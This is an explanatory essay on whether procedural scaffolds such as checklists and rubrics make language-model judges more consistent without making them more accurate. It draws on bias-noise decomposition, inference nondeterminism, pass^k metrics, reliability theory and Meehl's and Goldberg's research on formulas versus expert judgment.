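# Does procedural scaffolding make model judgments more consistent without making them more accurate?

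## What do consistency and accuracy mean, and what is a procedural scaffold?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned in training. Researchers and companies now use such models to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, which of two chatbot replies is better, or what mark an essay deserves. A model in this role is a model judge. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes the appeal of model judges as being automatic and easy to scale, whereas human rating takes time and money. People who set up a model judge often add a procedural scaffold, meaning steps that the model has to go through before or while it gives the judgment, such as a checklist, a rubric or a verification pass.

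It is less clear whether the steps make judgments more accurate. They may only make repeated judgments more alike and prevent the occasional skipped step, leaving the judgments about as right or wrong as before.

### One essay, twenty marks

Suppose a model marks one student essay ten times, out of 100, from an identical prompt each time. A panel of experienced examiners has already settled on 70. Asked simply for a mark, the model gives 62, 71, 66, 74, 58, 69, 77, 64, 70 and 59. The teacher then requires a checklist: a comment on thesis, evidence, counter-argument, structure and referencing before any mark. Ten more runs give 63, 64, 62, 63, 64, 63, 62, 63, 64 and 62. (The numbers are invented.)

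Accuracy is how close judgments come to the correct answer or, when none is available, to a reference label that people trust. The free marks differ from the panel's 70 by 5.4 points on average, and the checklist marks by 7. Consistency is how closely repeated judgments of the same case agree with one another, whether or not they are right. The free marks range over 19 points and the checklist marks over two. The checklist therefore made the grader far more consistent and somewhat less accurate. If the checklist marks had clustered around 70 instead, both consistency and accuracy would have improved, but the teacher could not have distinguished the two outcomes from the spread of the marks alone.

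Bias is the average error, and noise is the unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. The free marks average 67, a bias of minus 3, and the checklist marks average 63, a bias of minus 7. A teacher can remove most of the noise in the free marks by averaging them, but the bias remains however many marks the teacher averages. The average of a thousand more checklist marks would presumably still be about 63.

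The noise here is run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated runs of one model on the same input. The equivalent in people is occasion noise, as when an examiner marks more harshly late on a Friday. A second judge introduces two more kinds. If one judge gives every essay five points less than the other, the difference in average severity is level noise. If the two are equally severe overall but one rates the plain, well-sourced essays higher and the other the eloquent ones, the difference is pattern noise. A scaffold might well reduce one kind without changing the others, so researchers who report that noise fell need to specify which kind.

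Repeated runs are enough to measure a judge's consistency, but measuring its accuracy requires an external reference. Haldar and Hockenmaier distinguish a judge's self-reliability, which is its agreement with itself across runs with the same prompt and settings, from its agreement with human labels. They also point out that the human labels may be inconsistent, and that a benchmark with one human judgment per item provides no way to check. "Accuracy" against such labels is therefore agreement with a reference of unknown quality.

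High agreement rates can also arise by chance. If 95% of items carry the same label, two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Why the same model gives different marks

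A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score z by the temperature T before the conversion, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If a model about to write a letter grade gives B a probability of 55% and C 45% at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the odds and lowers C to about 40%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and every run should produce a B.

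Most model judges write some reasoning before the grade, and each token they write influences the next, so an early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that repeated runs of coding agents on the same tasks often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and went on to different strategies. Similarly, a judge that happens to start with an essay's weakest paragraph might end up giving a lower grade.

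A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable, but it doesn't remove a second source of variation, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates from sampling and which persists at temperature zero. Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round as they add, so the order of additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Inside a language model the discrepancies are usually tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case from greedy decoding in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed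 from that point on.

Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to variable scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same data, returns identical bits every time, even with parallel threads. It attributes the change to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order of addition in its low-level routines (kernels) depends on the batch size, which in turn depends on how busy the service is. This seems the better explanation when a user sends the same prompt twice to one service. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues are compatible with it, since they varied batch size and the type and number of processors.

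Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate timing test, these kernels increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Serving software has begun to adopt such kernels, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

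Many people still assume that temperature zero guarantees deterministic output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model-judge workflows among the systems that rest on this assumption. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of elementary tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe their model judge as "deterministic" and give its temperature as 0, but that setting would not be enough to make it deterministic on an ordinary shared server. Anthropic has warned in its documentation that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Some models no longer offer temperature zero at all. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and warns in its *Release notes* (2026) that the setting can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5.

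*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical effects also shift token probabilities at temperatures above zero. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. If this carries over to grading, borderline essays would be affected most.

A scaffold is only one way to make a judge give repeatable marks. Greedy decoding with batch-invariant kernels would remove run-to-run noise completely without a checklist, and the judge would return the same mark every time, even when that mark is wrong.

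### What a scaffold fixes

Scaffolds differ in which part of the judgment they hold still.

| Scaffold | What it fixes | In the essay case |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | What the model looks at | A comment on each of five features before the mark |
| Rubric | How it scores what it finds | A description of a 50, a 60 and a 70 |
| Order of reasoning | The sequence of steps | Restate the argument, list faults, then mark |
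| Verification pass | Whether there is a second look | Reread the essay against the draft mark |
| Mechanical combination | How the parts become one judgment | Five part-marks and a fixed weighted average |

Mechanical combination, the use of a fixed formula to turn separate ratings into one judgment, has an opposite: holistic judgment, where the judge forms one overall view without a formula. Real scaffolds often mix the kinds. In one of their experiments Haldar and Hockenmaier prompted the judge four times per summary, once each for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, on a scale of 1 to 5. That fixes what the judge looks at and the scale it uses, and leaves the four scores uncombined. (Engineers also use "scaffold" for the software that connects an agent to its tools, which is how Bjarnason and colleagues use the word. A procedural scaffold is about the steps of the judgment.)

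A "required" step may be enforced by software or only stated in written instructions, in which case a model can skip it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents under company policies that included both kinds of rule. Software rejected a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but other rules, such as baggage allowances, appeared only in the policy text, and the agent had to apply them itself. The difference matters to developers because, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, this model no longer accepts requests that force it to call a tool, so the developer has to say in the prompt when the tool applies. Anyone who needs a check to happen every time would have to run it in separate code.

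Whether a scaffold adds information also matters for accuracy. A fixed order of reasoning or an instruction to reread the essay adds none, because the model is still working with what it already had. A verification pass that looks up the student's references in a library catalogue does add information. Rubrics vary in how much they add. "Score the evidence from 1 to 5" adds almost nothing, while a rubric with a model answer attached may contain most of what the judge needs. Kelly and colleagues give their judge a reference answer or a rubric for every question, so its work is largely matching. A checklist gives the judge information about the standard, by listing the features somebody thinks important, but not about the essay. The weights in a formula add information if someone fitted them to past cases with known outcomes, but otherwise they may add little.

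A procedure that only rearranges information the model already has can still improve accuracy, because the model may otherwise fail to use some of it. But if an experiment compares a bare prompt with a rubric full of answers, we can't tell whether the procedure or the answers caused any difference in the results. A fairer comparison gives the model the same material in both conditions and includes the steps in only one.

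The free condition has changed. Anthropic states that users of Claude Opus 5.5 cannot turn off "thinking", the reasoning that the model produces before its answer. A "free" judgment from such a model already includes some reasoning, so the experiment compares steps that the model generates unprompted with steps that somebody prescribed.

### Mean pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, three measures are common. The mean pass rate, also called pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where each customer needs the right outcome. Pass@k came from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the one working program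 among many. When a model judge marks the same answer several times, there is no such test to identify the correct mark, so pass@k is of limited use.

If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Nobody knows p, so researchers run the task n times and count c successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the unbiased estimates are:

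pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Both formulas assume that the runs are exchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats runs as exchangeable when earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

In the essay example, suppose a mark counts as a success if it falls within five points of the panel's 70. Five of the ten free marks succeed, so the mean pass rate is 0.5. For k = 3, C(5, 3) = 10 of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible sets contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.083. Another 10 sets contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, or 0.917. None of the checklist marks succeeds, so all three measures are zero. Their pass^3 is zero however consistent they are, because pass^k measures dependable success rather than consistency alone. If the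 tolerance is eight points instead, all ten checklist marks succeed and their pass^3 is 1, while eight of the free marks succeed, giving a pass^3 of 56/120, or 0.467. When scores are reduced to pass or fail, the choice of tolerance can therefore reverse the comparison even though the marks are unchanged.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives a plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, alongside the unbiased one. The plug-in estimate is too high on average. For five successes in ten runs and k = 3, it gives 0.125 instead of 0.083. The unbiased estimate changes in large steps when n is small. Kelly and colleagues use six runs and k = 4, so a single failure lowers a question's pass^4 from 1 to 1/3.

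With several tasks, pass^k is estimated for each task and then averaged. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three-quarters of its tasks and 0.8 on the rest. Its mean pass rate is 0.35. Squaring that gives 0.12, but pass^2 is 0.19 because the successes are concentrated on the easier tasks. The gap can be large in real data. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 has a mean pass rate of 0.69. Raising that to the eighth power gives about 0.05, but the model's pass^8 is 0.44.

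### Three claims

The suggestion that scaffolds make judgments more consistent without making them more accurate contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One is that scaffolds reduce run-to-run noise. Testing it takes repeated runs on identical inputs, with and without the scaffold, and no reference labels.

Another is that scaffolds prevent omissions, where the model leaves out a required step or item rather than doing it wrongly. The evidence for this is a record of which steps were due and which were carried out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes measuring the share of required checks that ran before their deadline, and notes that this counts checks that were carried out, whether or not they were sound. A grader that writes "referencing: fine" without considering the bibliography would still be recorded as having completed that step.

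The remaining claim, that accuracy stays the same, does need trusted labels. It is the hardest to establish, because a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. In a useful test, researchers would decide in advance how large a change in accuracy must be to matter.

Taken strictly, the claims about omissions and accuracy conflict. If a skipped step ever causes a wrong mark, preventing the skip makes the marks more accurate. The conflict is mostly about how large that gain is. Suppose the free grader skips the word-limit check on one essay in a hundred and gets the mark wrong each time. A checklist that fixes only this raises the mean pass rate by one percentage point, which a study of a few hundred essays would probably miss. Whether one point matters depends on how much harm the errors do. In essay marking they may do little, but elsewhere a skipped step can belong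 to the tail, the rare and most damaging part of the distribution of failures.

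## Can judgments become more consistent without becoming more accurate?

For marks on a scale, less noise always means less error, provided that the bias stays the same. The algebra is short. Let y be one mark, t the correct mark, and a the average mark that the judge would give over endless runs on the same essay. The error of a single mark has two parts:

y − t = (y − a) + (a − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (y − a)², (a − t)² and a cross term, 2(y − a)(a − t). The cross term averages to zero over many runs, because a − t never changes and y − a averages to zero. That leaves:

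mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the marks, or how far they typically lie from their average. A judge with a bias of 3 and a noise of 4 has a mean squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. Halving the noise reduces it to 3² + 2² = 13. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, and concluded that reducing noise improves accuracy.

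If a procedure makes marks more consistent but no more accurate by this measure, it has also increased the bias. In the example, the bias would have to grow from 3 to about 4.6 to cancel the benefit of halving the noise. In the invented essay marks, the checklist cut the noise from 6.0 to 0.8 but moved the bias from −3 to −7, so the mean squared error rose from 44.8 to 49.6.

The equation holds for one essay at a time, and over a set of essays the average error can be misleading. Suppose a judge marks plain essays six points too low and eloquent ones six points too high. If the set contains equal numbers of each, the judge's average error is zero, but every essay has a squared error of 36. Kahneman focuses mostly on differences between people, where one person's quirks partly cancel another's. A single model judge's quirks aren't cancelled in this way, so they act as bias on each essay. The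 reference mark may vary too, because examiners disagree. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* includes a third term for that variation, which no change to the judge can reduce.

### Right-or-wrong judgments

Many model judges return a verdict instead of a mark, and then the claim can hold exactly. Give each item its own probability p that the judge gets it right on a single run, and write E for the average over items. The mean pass rate is then E[p], pass^k is E[p^k] and pass@k is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]. A fourth measure, self-agreement, is the chance that two runs on the same item return the same verdict:

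self-agreement = 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)]

If each run is right with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the wrong one. This assumes only two possible verdicts, so two wrong verdicts always match.

A judge might face 100 items, 60 with p = 0.8 and 40 with p = 0.3. If a procedure makes the judge return its usual verdict every time, the 60 items go to p = 1 and the 40 go to p = 0. The mean of p stays at 0.60, because the judge gains 12 correct verdicts on the first group (60 × 0.2) and loses 12 on the second (40 × 0.3). Self-agreement rises from 0.64 to 1. The first row of the table gives the other measures for this example, and the remaining rows start from different probabilities.

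| Before: 60 items / 40 items | Mean pass rate | Self-agreement | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 / p = 0.3 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 1 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.60 |
| p = 0.9 / p = 0.4 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 1 | 0.36 → 0.60 | 0.97 → 0.60 |
| p = 0.7 / p = 0.1 | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.68 → 1 | 0.10 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.60 |

The new mean is always 0.60, the share of items on which the usual verdict is right. This is an improvement only if the judge's original mean was lower. In the second row, the judge loses ten points of accuracy while pass^5 rises from 0.36 to 0.60, so a team that tracked only pass^5 would report a large success. Pass@5 falls because of the 40 items that the judge used to get right occasionally and now always gets wrong. Reruns now agree on those items, so comparing them would not reveal the errors.

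Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome into chance variation within items, E[p(1 − p)], and the variance of p between items. The two add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean pass rate. At a mean of 0.60, the total is 0.24. Before the change, 0.18 of this was within items and 0.06 was between them. Afterwards, all of it is between items. So if the mean stays fixed, a judge can only become more consistent by concentrating its errors on particular items. Here, 12 of every 40 wrong verdicts fell on the first group of items before the change, and all 40 fall on the second group after it.

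This is consistent with the squared-error result. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) decomposes the probability q of an error into squared bias, q², and variance, q(1 − q). The variance is zero when q is 0 or 1, but the squared bias is zero only when q is 0. In the first row of the table, average squared bias rises from 0.22 to 0.40 after the change and average variance falls from 0.18 to 0, so the average probability of an error stays at 0.40.

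Domingos defines the terms differently for right-or-wrong judgments. Bias is 1 if the usual verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the share of runs that depart from the usual verdict. Domingos had in mind a learner trained on different data sets, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated runs. With two possible verdicts, variance adds error on items where the usual verdict is right and removes error where it is wrong, since any departure from a wrong verdict is correct. In the first row, the bias is 0.40 before and after, the harmful variance adds 0.12, and the helpful variance removes 0.12. Either definition works, but two papers that report "bias" may define it differently.

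### Voting, and what real models do

Majority voting pushes p towards 0 or 1 in this way. *Odds Law* (2026) states this as a quantitative form of Condorcet's jury theorem. With two possible verdicts and independent runs, the majority converges on the right verdict if p is above one half and on the wrong one if p is below it. The further p is from one half, the faster the majority converges. Five votes turn 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.3 into 0.16, so the mean in the first example rises to 0.63, then returns to 0.60 as more votes are added.

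With more than two possible answers, voting need not drive accuracy to 0 on an item with p = 0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. Voting therefore helps less when a model repeats the same mistake.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small, older models on 198 graduate-level science questions, comparing single answers with a majority vote over 64. Voting raised mean accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The mean still rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many. Both models were usually wrong on this test, so they are close to a worst case, but the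 results show how a small change in the mean can hide large changes in both directions.

Better models have fewer items that they usually get wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. Each version answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Nobody prescribes the steps in a reasoning mode, so this is not quite a test of a procedural scaffold, but it counts against assuming that extra steps before an answer only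 make a model give the same verdicts more consistently.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured bias and variance directly. They had two open-weight models each generate 128 solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and puzzles, then score their own solutions. They counted an error when an incorrect solution scored at least as high as a correct one. As they averaged more repeated scores, variance generally kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimated by extrapolation that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Scoring solutions together in groups of eight reduced variance faster than scoring them in smaller groups, but it increased bias on the coding problems.

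Training can produce another pattern. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's performance on 507 simulated business tasks before and after fine-tuning. The mean pass rate rose in all five settings, including from 0.48 to 0.62 in banking support, and pass^k rose with it. Pass@20 hardly changed. The model mostly became more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes, and unlike the judge in the table, it did not lose the ones it did rarely. The observed pass rate still fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, though some of those drops will be due to chance.

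### Close calls

A threshold model gives one account of where the values of p come from. Suppose a judge decides whether essays pass. On each run it forms an internal score, which varies with standard deviation σ, and it returns "pass" if the score is above a cut-off. Let d be the distance from the cut-off to the judge's average score for an essay, counted as positive if the average lies on the correct side and negative if it lies on the wrong side. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then

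p = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose 70% of essays have d = 0.5 and 30% have d = −0.5. With σ = 1, the judge is right 69% of the time on the first group and 31% of the time on the second, for a mean accuracy of 0.58. Cutting σ to 0.25 changes these rates to 98% and 2%, which raises mean accuracy to 0.69 and self-agreement from 0.57 to 0.96. Consistency and accuracy both improve, although the judge has no new information and d is unchanged for every essay, because noise was flipping more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If 70% of essays have d = −0.5 instead, the same cut in noise lowers mean accuracy from 0.42 to 0.31. With an even split, mean accuracy is 0.50 at any level of noise.

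A judge whose usual verdict is right on most items can still become less accurate when noise is reduced. Suppose the 70% are easy, with d = 2, and the other 30% are narrow mistakes, with d = −0.2. The judge is then right 81% of the time at σ = 1 but only 76% of the time at σ = 0.25. It had almost nothing to gain on the easy essays, and on the narrow mistakes the noise had been producing a correct verdict about two times in five. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the judge's usual verdict tends to be right on the close calls. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, made the general point about statistical classifiers, in which bias and variance combine very differently than they do in squared error.

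The model holds d fixed while σ changes, but a real scaffold could change both. A checklist that makes the judge look at the bibliography may shift the judge's average score for an essay with invented references, perhaps across the cut-off. Researchers can separate the two effects by running each condition many times and comparing the majority verdicts. If every essay gets the same majority verdict with and without the scaffold, the scaffold has moved no essay across the cut-off, and any change in accuracy comes from how reliably the judge returns the verdict it already favoured. If some majority verdicts flip, the scaffold has changed which verdict the judge favours on those essays, which could raise or lower accuracy.

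### Why averaging many criteria steadies a grade

The forum post *Making LLM Graders Consistent* proposes a scaffold for grading texts such as poems. The model devises a dozen or two criteria, which stay the same for every text. It scores each text from 1 to 10 on each criterion, ideally in a separate call for each, and the grade is the average. The post argues, without reporting an experiment, that the quality of the criteria affects accuracy but matters little for consistency. Consistent grades would then need only "relevant but somewhat arbitrary" criteria, such as whether a poem has a strong first sentence or an effective conclusion.

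The argument rests on the variance of an average. Suppose there are m criteria, each score has a run-to-run variance of σ², and the errors of any two criteria have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by m²:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance is σ²/m, so averaging 16 criteria cuts the standard deviation to a quarter. If ρ is 0.2, the same 16 criteria only halve it, and adding more can't reduce it below about 45% of its original value. If ρ is 1, averaging does nothing. The formula also applies to an average over several models, where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

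The formula has no term for whether the criteria are relevant to good poetry, so the post is right that a grader can become steadier on poor criteria. Sixteen irrelevant features would also give a steady grade. But a criterion's quality also depends on how clearly it is defined, which can affect both σ and ρ.

Vague criteria probably have a larger σ. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, on one set of chatbot replies, judges' reliability was 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity, but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. On another set, more detailed prompts for the criteria substantially reduced the variation in scores. These results contradict the corollary in its broad form. Suppose one list of 16 criteria has σ = 1, a vaguer list of 16 has σ = 2, and the errors are independent. The averages then have a noise of 0.25 and 0.5. Both are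 steadier than a single overall score with a noise of 1.5, as the post predicts, but the vaguer list's average is still twice as noisy as the other.

The value of ρ depends on whether the model scores the criteria in one call or in separate calls. In one call, each score can influence the next, and a harsh start may lower all of them. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the average of 16 scores has a noise of 1.46, which is hardly better than the single score. Separate calls make independent random draws, so ρ for run-to-run noise should be close to zero even if the criteria overlap. The post's advice to use separate calls is therefore more important than it may seem.

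Another reason for separate calls is what psychologists call the halo effect, the tendency of a general impression to colour every separate rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main runs for this reason. But if the text itself produces the impression, it will recur in every call as a shared bias that averaging cannot remove. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, model judges had a median halo of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, against 0.36 to 0.59 for human raters. The audit also found that these values depend heavily on how they are calculated. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed them without the models.

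The claim that averaging "will almost always be more consistent than scoring in one shot" also rests on an uneven comparison, because scoring 16 criteria separately takes 16 calls instead of one. The same number of calls could produce 16 overall scores, and their average would have a quarter of the noise of a single score. To show that the criteria themselves help, a test would have to compare the two averages using the same number of calls.

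RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* tested several grading methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded work. Methods that split the grade into separate criteria were consistently less accurate than simpler ones. A method with a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

### How reliability limits the correlation with truth

A grader that gives every poem a 7 has no noise, but it is useless for telling poems apart. Averaging can push a grader in this direction. Suppose single overall scores have a noise of 1.5, and the poems' true average scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging scores on sixteen arbitrary criteria might cut the noise to 0.375, but if poems that do well on some criteria do badly on others, the spread between poems might shrink to 0.4.

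Reliability takes both quantities into account. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between cases:

reliability = between-case variance / (between-case variance + noise²)

In the poetry example, reliability is 0.50 for the single scores and 0.53 for the average of arbitrary criteria. Averaging makes the grades four times steadier but the ranking of the poems hardly more repeatable. Well-chosen criteria that kept a spread of 1.2 would have a reliability of 0.91, so the consistency of the ranking depends heavily on the quality of the criteria.

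Reliability in turn limits how well scores can correlate with the truth. As *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows, random errors widen the spread of the scores without adding to their covariance with anything else, so they always shrink a correlation. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the reference)

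The "true" correlation is what researchers would find if neither the judge's scores nor the reference contained noise. With a perfect reference, a judge with a reliability of 0.5 cannot exceed a correlation of 0.71, and one with a reliability of 0.9 cannot exceed 0.95. Observed correlations can be much lower. If the true correlation is 0.4, raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the observed correlation from 0.28 to 0.38. If the procedure that makes the judge more consistent also narrows what it considers, so that the true correlation drops to 0.30, the whole gain disappears. (The lens model, from research on expert judgment, contains a similar product.) Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a judge that marks every essay 20 points too low can still have a correlation of 1.

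The formula needs a reliability figure that describes the judge, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that some standard statistics do not describe it. In the paper's example, one such statistic was 0.52 and would have been the same for a scorer that made no errors, because it depended largely on the set of responses. Estimating reliability from repeated runs of the judge on the same responses avoids this problem.

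An unreliable reference also limits how strongly a judge's scores can correlate with it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. When the researchers randomly split the workers in half, the two groups' ratings barely agreed. This implied a reliability of 0.093 and a maximum correlation of about 0.30, even for a flawless judge. That maximum depends on the usual assumptions about measurement error, and the reported uncertainty would put it anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. A low correlation with such ratings would therefore be weak evidence about the judge's accuracy.

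Reliable human ratings do not settle whether a judge is accurate, because its agreement with them can depend on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, so noise could not explain the gap. The two groups were consistently rating different things, and the judge's scores happened to be closer to the experts' ratings.

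## What did research on formulas versus expert judgment find?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that reviewed roughly 20 studies comparing experts' holistic judgments with formulas for making forecasts about people. In every study, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts. Critics objected that the comparison was artificial, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, counts his answer to them among his main contributions.

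Later reviews found similar results. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) covered 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. Experts did better in no more than 5% of those studies, according to a 1996 preface by Meehl quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10% in studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

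These totals don't show why the formulas did well. A formula fitted to past outcomes usually has better weights than the expert and also applies them the same way to every case. To see how much consistency contributes, researchers have to make the expert's judgments consistent without improving the weights.

### A formula fitted to the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to do this. The data came from 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores in this version, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every set of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The method treats each psychologist separately:

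1. Take the psychologist's own ratings, right or wrong, as the thing to predict.
2. Use linear regression to find the 11 weights, one per score, that best reproduce those ratings.
3. Apply the weights to every patient. The result is roughly the rating that the psychologist would have given by following the same policy every time.
4. Correlate the psychologist's ratings with the actual diagnoses, then do the same for the formula's ratings.

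The diagnoses are used only in the last step, so they could not have influenced the formula. It was still more accurate than the psychologist it was based on in 86% of cases. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The explanation is that people apply their own policy inconsistently because they get tired, bored and distracted, while the formula applies it the same way every time. Psychologists call this technique bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

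The gain was small, though. Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to that average reached 0.33.

### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows where these numbers come from. It treats the judgment and the truth as two separate functions of the same visible facts, called cues. One linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues and another predicts the judge's verdicts from them. The equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

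r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a (achievement) is the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
- R_e (predictability) is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them.
- R_s (consistency) is the correlation between the judgments and the best linear formula for the judge.
- G (matching) is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and it is high when the judge's weights resemble the ones that work.
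- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge has valid knowledge that a linear formula misses.

Replacing a judge with a formula of that judge sets R_s to 1. The term with C vanishes, and accuracy becomes G × R_e.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The first term is 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which together match the observed correlation of 0.28 apart from rounding. With perfect consistency, the correlation would have been 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. With ideal weights and the same inconsistency, it would have been about 0.40. Poor weights therefore reduced these psychologists' accuracy more than inconsistency did. The equation also explains why the formula could not improve on the average of all 29. Averaging had already raised R_s to 0.89 and C to 0.13, so there was little inconsistency left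 to remove and more valid non-linear judgment to lose.

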